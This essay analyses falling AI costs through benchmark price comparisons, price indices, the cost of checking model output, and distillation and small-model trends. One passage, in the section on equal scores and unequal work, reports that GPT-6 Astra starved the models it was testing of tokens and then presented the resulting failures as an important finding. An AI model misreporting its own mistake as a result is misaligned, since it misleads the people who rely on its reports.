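In an example from Roodman and Bye, OpenAI's o3, released on 31 January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. That 725-fold fall, or about 80× a year, is five times the 140-fold fall that the illustration gives for 18 months.

The model and date in this example do not match. On 31 January, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3. OpenAI had previewed the full o3 in December 2024 but did not put it on sale until April 2025.

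The cost of 30 cents per question looks more like that of the full o3 than that of o3-mini. LLM Stats' *o3-mini* lists the smaller model at $4.40 per million output tokens, so 30 cents would buy about 68,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words of reasoning about one multiple-choice question. The full o3 launched at $40 per million output tokens, so 30 cents would buy 7,500 tokens, a more ordinary amount for a hard science question.

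The score may support the same conclusion. According to TechSpot, Roodman's main measure on this benchmark was the cost of scoring at least 81.25%. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average, and 81.25% is exactly three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%. The "75%" in the example could therefore be a score corrected for guessing. OpenAI reported that o3-mini got 79.7% of the questions right at its highest reasoning setting, just below 81.25%, and that o3 got 83.3%.

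The example most likely combines the cost of o3 with the release date of o3-mini. If so, the fall took about 15 months, at an annual rate of about 190×. If the model was in fact o3-mini, the rate of about 80× is correct.

The other end of the comparison also needs care, because OpenAI changed Luna's price soon after announcing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut these prices by 80% on 30 July, to $0.20 and $1.20.

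Roodman and Bye almost certainly used the lower price. At $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys only 67 tokens, or about 50 words, even if reading the question costs nothing. Luna seems to need some reasoning, since LLMBase lists its GPQA score without reasoning as 64.5%. At the reduced price, the same money buys up to 333 tokens, which is still few but more believable.

The 80% cut divided Luna's price by five. The day before it, Luna was only about 145 times cheaper than the 2025 model, rather than 725 times. On a log scale, about a quarter of the whole decline therefore happened on one day. The saving was real for anyone who bought access to Luna after 30 July, but its timing was a single company's decision. The 145-fold fall is close to the 140-fold fall in the illustration, though the uncertainty about the first model makes the match weak evidence.

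The cut also came more than a year after the level was first reached, when the average rate should have slowed considerably. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. By then, token prices in this line of small models had fallen at least tenfold in under three months, roughly what the illustration would give for a whole year at that age. The saving would be smaller if the newer model used more tokens, but the fall is still large for a level that was no longer new.

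### Systems that were expensive when they first reached a level

OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 is one of the clearest cases of a notable result that was very expensive to achieve. The model set records on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. It scored 75.7% at a lower computing setting and 87.5% at a higher one, which used 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, first estimated the cost at about $20 a task for the lower score and $3,000 for the higher.

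Both figures were estimates, because OpenAI had not put the model on sale. In 2025 ARC Prize decided that o1-pro, an expensive model OpenAI did sell, was a better guide to the cost, and raised its estimates about tenfold. Aigazine reports the revised figure for the lower setting, $200 a task.

Within about a year, other OpenAI models came close to the lower score and passed the higher one.

| o3 preview, December 2024 | Estimated cost per task | Later model | Cost per task | Fall |
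|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.7% | $20, later $200 | GPT-5.1, 72.8% | $0.67 | 30× or 300× |
| 87.5% | $3,000, later up to $30,000 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | $11.64 | 260× to 2,600× |

When ARC Prize verified the GPT-5.2 Pro result in December 2025, it estimated an improvement of about 390-fold in one year, this time using an estimated cost of $4,500 for the older model. The comparison at the lower score slightly favors GPT-5.1, which scored just below the preview.

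The illustration gives a 38-fold fall in the first year. The price of the higher score fell much faster than that on all of these estimates. The price of the lower score fell either slightly less than 38-fold or about eight times as much, depending on the launch cost. The launch price of a first human-level system could be similarly uncertain. If its developer demonstrates it before selling it, outsiders may have to guess that price, and a tenfold error would carry through every later calculation.

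The o3 preview also supports the idea that the first methods to reach a capability level are wasteful. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle at the higher setting and six at the lower one, and the extra computing raised its score by about 12 points. A later model that needed far fewer attempts could match the result at a small fraction of the cost, even if the price per token stayed the same.

Chess offers an older comparison, measured in hardware rather than prices. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 480 specially designed chess chips and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. In late 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a computer with two ordinary processors. It examined about 8 million positions a second, so its method of selecting positions to examine was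 far better than Deep Blue's. By 2009 a chess program running on a mobile phone had won a tournament at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

Costs fell faster in Go. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 used 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, spread over many machines. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, using a single machine with four chips, a twelfth as many. The newer chips were more powerful, so the cost may have fallen by less than the number of chips. But the 2017 version was also much better than the one that beat Lee, and matching the older version's strength would have taken even less hardware.

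IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match, and chess programmers with much smaller budgets took about nine years to beat a reigning champion in a match on ordinary hardware. DeepMind, by contrast, kept improving AlphaGo with the same team and chips from the same company. Neither system faced much commercial competition at its own level, so the fast fall in Go can't have come from rivals forcing down a price premium. It came from DeepMind continuing to work on an ability it already had, and the developer of a first human-level system would have strong reasons to do the same.

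## Whether finished work gets cheaper as fast as benchmark answers

Employers using a human-level system would care more about the cost of a finished job than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye estimate that benchmark costs fall 13× a year, but they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Among broader measures, Zhu's index of the whole market falls by only about 1.7× a year, while two analyses that price AI by the task found falls of 30× a year or more.

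### A price index for the whole market

Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following each product over time, which misses most of the progress in AI. If a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then launches a much better one at the same price, capability has become cheaper. But neither model's price has changed, so this method records no fall.

Correcting for this requires a measure of quality that covers every model, even though few models have taken all the same tests. Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks using a method from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, the method assumes that

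logit(score) = *a* × (*θ* − *d*) + error

Here *θ* is the model's quality, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose quality equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit better should score about 73%. Ten "anchor" benchmarks have been run on both older and newer models, so both can be placed on one scale.

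Zhu then matched the quality estimates to the posted prices of about 500 models and fitted

ln(price) = *α* + *β* × *θ* + *δ*(month)

The coefficient *β* is the price premium for better models. The month-to-month change in *δ* is the change in price for a model of fixed quality. Because the premium shrank over time, Zhu fitted the equation to overlapping 13-month periods and joined the results.

The first version of the study gave three very different estimates of how fast AI was getting cheaper. The November revision lowered two of them and withdrew the third.

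| Log points a year, from January 2025 | First version, September 2026 | Revised version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of the same model | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fall in the quality-adjusted price | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Price per completed task | Stopped falling | Withdrawn |

The lower figures are lower because they exclude August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived ones. The index fell sharply that month, but the median price change among the 203 models priced in both July and August was zero, so the fall came from the change of source.

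On the revised figures, the price of a given model falls about 7% a year, while the price of a given level of quality falls about 40%. All of the quality-adjusted decline came from better models, since the average price of the models on sale did not fall. Two of the 18 monthly changes made up half of the decline, and the index did not fall over the last seven months. The estimated rate of decline ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 log points a year, or about 1.4× to 2.4×, depending on the choice of anchor benchmarks and the allowance for errors in the quality estimates.

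The withdrawn result would have been the most relevant to finished work. Zhu estimated the price per task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. But Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to earlier months too. Three versions of the calculation gave annual price changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 log points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. These data therefore cannot show whether completed tasks became cheaper or more expensive.

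### What happens without the suspect benchmarks

Zhu also audited the quality scale for contamination, meaning scores inflated by training on benchmark questions. The planned test compared models released before a benchmark's publication with models released after it. Seven of the ten anchor benchmarks are too old to test this way because almost no models predate them. The other three showed a difference, including WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

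A second test compared models by release year. Six of the nine anchors it could cover worked differently for older and newer models of similar quality. This is consistent with contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. The six included GPQA Diamond, the science test used to measure several of the fastest published price falls, but not WeirdML.

Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998). But in the first version, removing them slowed the index by 0.49 log points a year, about two thirds of the headline rate. In the revision, the slowdown is 0.40 or 0.51 under two ways of handling errors in the quality estimates, but only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, under the method Zhu had committed to in advance.

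The index can change this much because it depends on how much each improvement in quality is worth, which a ranking does not show. Taking the quality estimates at face value, a model one standard deviation better typically cost 2.7 times as much with all ten anchors and 1.6 times as much without the six. In both cases, the models on sale improved by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, so the improvement was worth about 1.5 log points with all the anchors and about 0.7 without the six.

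Studies that track the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score avoid this problem because they don't need to value the gap between two models. But they are more exposed to contamination itself, because each price depends on a single model.

### Faster falls in the price of a task

The analysis that found costs on coding tasks halving about every two months used WeirdML and a second benchmark, Aider Polyglot, which has 225 exercises in six programming languages. On WeirdML, a model gets up to five rounds to write and revise its code, and the cost includes all of them. The analyst set score thresholds five percentage points apart, up to 55%, and found the cheapest model that reached each threshold at each date. The analyst then divided that model's cost by the cost when a model first reached that threshold, and fitted one line to the results for all the thresholds.

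The estimated rate at which costs fall depends on how the line is fitted. Ordinary regression, which treats the scatter around the line as error in the costs, gives the slowest fall. Treating the scatter as error in the timing gives the fastest. The headline figures allow for both.

| Benchmark | Halving time: slowest fit | Headline fit | Fastest fit | Annual fall factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 2.4 months | 2.0 months | 1.7 months | 33×, 65×, 146× |
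| Aider Polyglot | 2.4 months | 1.4 months | 1.0 month | 31×, 365×, 3,200× |

The Aider data cover only about a year and leave out many small, cheap models, so the faster figures for that benchmark are weak evidence. Even the WeirdML headline rate looks too high for the period as a whole. If prices halved every two months, a given score would become about 4,000 times cheaper to reach in two years, but the analyst says the actual two-year falls were often more than 100-fold. Matching GPT-4 became about 430 times cheaper over roughly that time, or about 21× a year. One likely reason for the difference is that the fitted line combines old score levels with new ones, and prices tend to fall fastest when a level is new.

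The analyst also ran all the models in the summer of 2025 and treated the costs from those runs as each model's cost at release. Open-weight models may have cost more at release, which would make the early prices in the data too low.

CatalystNeuro estimated, for a later period and a wider range of tasks, that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. It measured ability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, make up 34% of the score, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general ability the rest. The cost of one level on this index fell 56-fold in under six months, from $1.22 a task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August.

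Part of that fall may have come from OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July. If Luna set the August price, the capability level had become only about 11 times cheaper before the cut.

CatalystNeuro also gives an example from its own work, in which a model read about 10,000 scientific papers to find those that had reused data from a public archive. In August 2026 this cost a little over $100, or about a cent a paper, using a model as capable as the best ones from that spring. At March prices it would have cost several thousand dollars. This job is closer to paid work than a benchmark is, but the figures cover only the model's fees, not the cost of checking its answers.

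### Why the rates conflict

Much of the conflict comes from whether an analysis measures the lowest price or the average price. Suppose ten equally good models each cost $10, and a new model of the same quality launches at $0.10. The lowest price for that quality falls by a factor of 100, but the geometric mean price falls by only 34%, because ten of the eleven models still cost $10. Zhu's index resembles the average-price calculation, while the coding analysis and CatalystNeuro's used the lowest price.

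The index also gives each listing the same weight, even if hardly anyone buys it. Zhu checked the effect of this on 56 models in 2025. With equal weights, their quality-adjusted price fell by 1.94 log points a year, or about 7×. Giving more weight to the models that customers used most raised the rate to 3.07 log points, or about 22×. The check used a different estimation method from the main index, so the choice of models may not explain the whole gap. Still, Zhu's approach can produce rates as high as Roodman's when it gives more weight to heavily used models. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found slower falls when they included every model.

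The different periods covered may explain part of the gap between the index and the coding analysis, which runs from 2023 to the summer of 2025 and overlaps with the index for only about half a year. They do not explain the gap between the index and CatalystNeuro, because CatalystNeuro's 56-fold fall came between February and August 2026, almost exactly when the index was flat.

The extra tokens that reasoning models use also can't explain the difference, because the faster falls come from the analyses that count whole tasks. Changes in discounts could matter, since buyers' actual costs have fallen faster than the index if discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk.

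It is unclear why the average price of quality stopped falling in 2026 while the lowest price apparently fell faster than before. A few new models may have undercut a market in which most sellers changed little, but there is too little data on tasks to test this. Zhu's token counts cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Roodman's study between April 2025 and July 2026.

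For someone who needs a particular job done, the cheapest adequate model matters more than the average one, so the faster rates of price decline are the better starting point. But using them means assuming that two models with the same benchmark score will do the job equally well.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI tested this assumption on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards as for an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

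In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean that the models had finished two thirds of the work. Someone still had to find and fix the mistakes, which were not always obvious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

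*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work tasks, including the two that were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Despite their similar benchmark results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

A combined index can hide this kind of difference because models with different strengths may reach the same total. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Zhu could not settle whether model quality is a single trait or several, but found that model rankings on a school mathematics test agreed poorly with rankings on older knowledge tests.

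If a cheap new model matches an expensive old one on an index but does worse work, the price of reaching that score has fallen more than the price of getting the work done. Small models may be especially prone to this if they are brittle outside the tasks they trained on. The opposite can also happen, since a newer model may be better at work than its score suggests. The 17-point gap between two leading models shows how large the error can be, but not that cheaper models are usually worse at work than their scores imply.

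### The cost of a result that someone accepts

The cost-of-pass formula of Erol and colleagues can be extended to include checking. If an attempt costs *C*, a check costs *H*, and a share *p* of attempts is good enough, the average cost of an accepted result is

(*C* + *H*) / *p*

This assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that each new attempt has the same chance of success.

Take a made-up job that a person would do for $400. At launch, a model charges $100 an attempt, each check takes $40 worth of someone's time, and half of the attempts are good enough. If the model's price then falls 13× a year and nothing else changes, the costs are:

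| | At launch | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's fee per attempt | $100 | $7.69 | $0.59 |
| Checking per attempt | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Cost per accepted result | $280 | $95 | $81 |

The model's fee falls 169-fold in two years, but an accepted result gets only about 3.4 times cheaper. Even if the model were free, an accepted result would still cost $80, the price of two checks. Raising the share of acceptable attempts from 50% to 90% would save more than a free model, cutting the cost after two years to about $45.

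Retrying may not help if the job is too hard for the model. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. When the benchmark came out, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In later results, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. These are shares of projects, so an agent that fails a project once might fail it every time.

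In that case, a buyer might allow one attempt and hire a person if it fails. The average cost is then *C* + *H* + (1 − *p*) × *W*, where *W* is the person's fee. For the $400 job, with the same $40 check and a free model, the average is about $377 at Fable 5's success rate, $407 at Opus 4.8's and $415 at GPT-5.5's. At the two lower rates, trying the free model first costs more than hiring the person straight away. Trying a free model first saves money only if its success rate is above *H*/*W*, which is 10% here.

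Buyers can get finished work for less if they know in advance which jobs a model will get right. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Hong and colleagues say the organisation now partly automates this step. The cost of finished work may therefore drop suddenly for each kind of task once models become reliable enough at it, even if the price of using them falls smoothly.

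Checking slows the fall in cost much less when a system is very expensive at launch. Suppose each attempt at the $400 job initially costs $40,000, each check costs $40, and 90% of attempts are good enough. If the model's fee falls 13-fold a year, an accepted result would cost about $44,500 at launch and about $307 two years later. That is a 145-fold drop, close to the 169-fold drop in the fee. Checking would slow the decline noticeably only once the fee had fallen to a few times the cost of a check, and by then the system would already be cheaper than the person.

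## Training small models to match large ones

Smaller models cost less to run, so a capability level gets cheaper when a smaller model reaches it. Developers achieve this partly through distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They also train small models for longer and design models that use only part of the network for each token.

### Why size sets running cost

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To produce a token, the computer multiplies each parameter in use by some input and adds the result to a running total. That is about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 140 trillion operations with 70 billion parameters and about 14 trillion with 7 billion. Long inputs add more work because the model also relates each new token to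 earlier ones.

Only the parameters in use count towards this arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic as a 3-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the hardware still has to store all 35 billion, because the next token may need different experts.

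A smaller model can save arithmetic, memory or both. The two savings often differ by a factor of ten or more, so comparing models by total size can make one look much cheaper to run than it is.

### Three ways to distil a model

Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. In the oldest form of distillation for neural networks, the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score *z*, then converts the scores into probabilities:

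*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a score of 6, Sydney 4 and Melbourne 2. Ignoring all other words, the student could learn from any of these targets:

| Target for the student | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
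| Ordinary text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher at *T* = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Teacher at *T* = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Ordinary text shows only which word came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, so the student learns more from each example. The higher temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. The student then adjusts its own probabilities, *q*, to reduce the loss

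*L* = *T*² × Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

with both sets of probabilities at the same temperature. The sum is zero only when the two sets match. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly *T*², and multiplying by *T*² restores it. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean proposed this loss in 2015, and developers often combine it with the usual loss on the correct answer.

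Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal its full probabilities, so training a small model to copy them is mainly an option for the large model's owner or for anyone using an open-weight teacher. The method is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

A second method needs only the teacher's text output. The teacher answers a large number of questions and writes out its reasoning, and the developer throws away answers that fail a check. The student then trains on the rest, learning to predict each token from those before it. This is commonly called distillation, though Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the term is inaccurate. It also reports that about 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are enough to train a student this way. A model's original training uses trillions of tokens.

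The weakness of this method is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. A small early mistake can lead the student into situations the teacher's answers never covered, where it is more likely to make another.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer while the teacher grades each token. If the student gave a token probability *q* and the teacher gives it probability *p*, the penalty is ln(*q*/*p*). For example, if the student gave 50% to a token that the teacher gives 1%, the penalty is ln(50), or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. Training lowers the average penalty over the student's own answers. Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas these grades show which step went wrong.

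*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, using mathematics problems, a Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion parameters and students with 1.7 and 4 billion. The larger student needs less than a seventh of the teacher's memory, but slightly more arithmetic per token because the teacher has only about 3 billion active parameters. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites versions of the method for images and for agents, which are closer than mathematics problems to what a human-level system would do.

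### What distilling DeepSeek-R1 saved

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with several smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on R1's answers. Epoch AI lists scores for four of these smaller models that were based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. How much computation each one saves relative to R1 depends on its number of active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Saving in arithmetic per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
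|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 1.2× | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 2.6× | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 5.3× | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 25× | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student does almost as much arithmetic as R1, but it needs much less memory because R1 has about 21 times as many parameters, 671 billion in total. The student can therefore run on one chip instead of the multi-chip server that R1 needs.

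How much of R1's ability the student models keep depends on the test. On MATH, the 7B student does a fifth of R1's arithmetic and scores less than five points lower. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, R1 scores 46.5 points above chance and the smallest student only 8.8. A buyer could have had most of R1's ability in competition mathematics for a small fraction of the cost, but not most of its scientific knowledge.

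Some of these scores may also be too high. DeepSeek reported 59.1% on GPQA Diamond for the 14B student, while Epoch AI lists 48% in its data on models for home computers. If the lower figure is right, the gap between the 14B student and its teacher is almost twice as large as DeepSeek's figures imply.

Students still improved quickly. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. In the same Epoch AI data, this model scores 61% on GPQA Diamond, against 62% for January's 32B student, and the two tie on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. The model size needed for those scores fell by a factor of four in four months, though the newer student also started from a better base model.

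Savings across a broad range of abilities are harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks the evidence weakly suggests a several-fold gain in computing efficiency. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but on some other benchmarks the mini models do considerably worse than the larger ones.

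### Longer training and partial networks

A small model can also become more capable by training on more data, without a teacher. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a standard kind of formula for this trade-off:

*L* = *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*)

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. A developer can cut *N* and offset the increase in *L* by raising *D*. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion more carefully cleaned tokens. The extra training can pay for itself because a smaller model costs less each time it is used.

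The formula also implies that a model with too few parameters can never reach a given error through more data alone, because increasing *D* does not reduce the first term. Better data or a better design can still change the constants and lower the minimum size.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation by leaving most of the network unused for each token. Three of Alibaba's open-weight models from 2026 show how much the savings can vary. Alibaba reported the scores itself, and they appear in The Decoder's articles *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* and *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*.

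| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 76.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 77.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 73.4 | 51.5 |

Alibaba Cloud advertises that the 27B model beats models up to 15 times its total size. But the 27B model is dense, so it needs about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as the 397B model. The 35B model scores slightly lower than the 397B model but needs less than a fifth of the arithmetic and less than a tenth of the memory. That makes the 35B model more impressive than the 27B model for someone paying to run a model at scale.

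Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026. According to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, it scores 25 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its highest reasoning setting. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-27B scores five points lower, though it uses nine times as many parameters per token. Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters in total, scores two points lower. Two commercial models, Mistral Large 4 and GPT-6 Luna, score close to it, at 26 and 28. The leading models score far higher, and Qwen4-35B-A3B may use many tokens at its highest setting.

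The model runs on a good home computer because the hardware can store each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, which compresses open-weight models, recommends a version at about four bits per parameter for devices with 24 GB of memory. Although the model's name gives 35 billion parameters, Qwen's official download has 57 billion. The difference appears to be a large lookup table of text patterns that can stay on disk until it is used. Much of the model's low cost therefore comes from its architecture, and distillation may have contributed little or nothing.

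### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly the size needed for a given ability shrinks. Their measure, capability density, compares a model with a standard family of reference models:

1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of data, and fitted the formula above to the errors.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve linking a model's error to its benchmark score. The smallest models do little better than guessing, so this step used stronger models.
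3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to the number of parameters that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match it. This is the model's effective size.
4. They divided the effective size by the actual size. A 9-billion-parameter model that performs like a 27-billion reference model has a density of 3.

The researchers measured the density of 29 open-weight models using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models had reached about 3. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which would make the model needed for a fixed score about 12 times smaller each year. Tsinghua University's account of the "Densing Law", proposed by Sun Maosong's team, gives an updated doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025,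 or about an 11-fold increase in density each year.

One pair of models shows the trend directly. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters.

The result also allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall in prices came from smaller models. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest price for beating GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop, or about eight halvings in 20 months. Density would have doubled about six times in that period. If halving a model's size halves its cost, smaller models account for about six of the eight halvings. The other two would come from faster serving, better chips and lower margins. The split is approximate because the densities come from open-weight models, while the prices at both ends of the period are for closed models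 of undisclosed size.

Xiao and colleagues credit this trend mainly to more and better training data, and distillation does not seem to have driven it. They compared several models made by distillation or pruning (removing the less useful parts of a network) with the larger originals, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. The rest were cheaper to run than the originals but had lost more ability than their smaller size could account for. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the developers had not trained these models for long enough.

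However, the study covers only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The R1 students gained most of their ability in that later training, so the densing law could leave out much of what distillation now contributes. The law also relies on extrapolating from reference models with under a billion parameters to effective sizes of tens of billions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could make newer models look denser than they are.

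### How long small models take to catch up

The densing law describes how fast models shrink, but not how long small models take to match a new frontier ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

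Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, allows a rough update. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of 144 for a model from February 2026 that is small enough to fit on such a card when compressed. Epoch AI's record of the index shows that frontier models first passed that score in March 2025, about 11 months earlier. Given the margins of error on the scores, the lag could be anywhere from about 10 to 14 months. It was therefore probably near the top of the 2025 range or slightly above it in early 2026, with no sign that small models were closing the gap.

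When size isn't restricted, open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed it by four months on average since January 2026. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one was 93 days behind on 3 December. A frontier ability thus seems to take roughly half a year longer to reach a model that runs on one gaming card than to reach a large open-weight model.

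If a first human-level system followed the same path, it would be very cheap to run about a year after launch. A $2,500 card that runs day and night for three years costs about 10 cents an hour, plus a similar amount for electricity. Even if one card worked at a tenth of a person's speed, an hour of human work would cost about $2.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that small models' accuracy per watt rose only 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, including gains from better chips. This measure understates how much cheaper a fixed ability has become, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. For example, if a small model's accuracy rises from 40% to 80% with no change in power, its accuracy per watt only doubles, even if reaching 80% used to take a model fifty times as large.

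### What small models may lack

Benchmarks probably make the delay look shorter than it is. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher on GPQA Diamond than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model from six months earlier. But it rated below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in LMArena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Phi 4 was therefore less than six months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond but more than 18 months behind in LMArena. Epoch AI's figure of a 900× annual price fall is also based on Phi 4.

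Private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, suggest a similar problem in larger models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. If the same correction applied to models that fit on a gaming card, the 11-month gap would become nearly two years. The correction may be too large, since some private testers ran the open models through outside companies that may have served them badly.

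Knowledge is hard to compress into a small model, which has fewer parameters in which to store facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. Looking facts up can help, but only if the model can identify which facts it lacks. Epoch AI also finds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, which would show up more when people use an assistant for varied work than it does on benchmarks.

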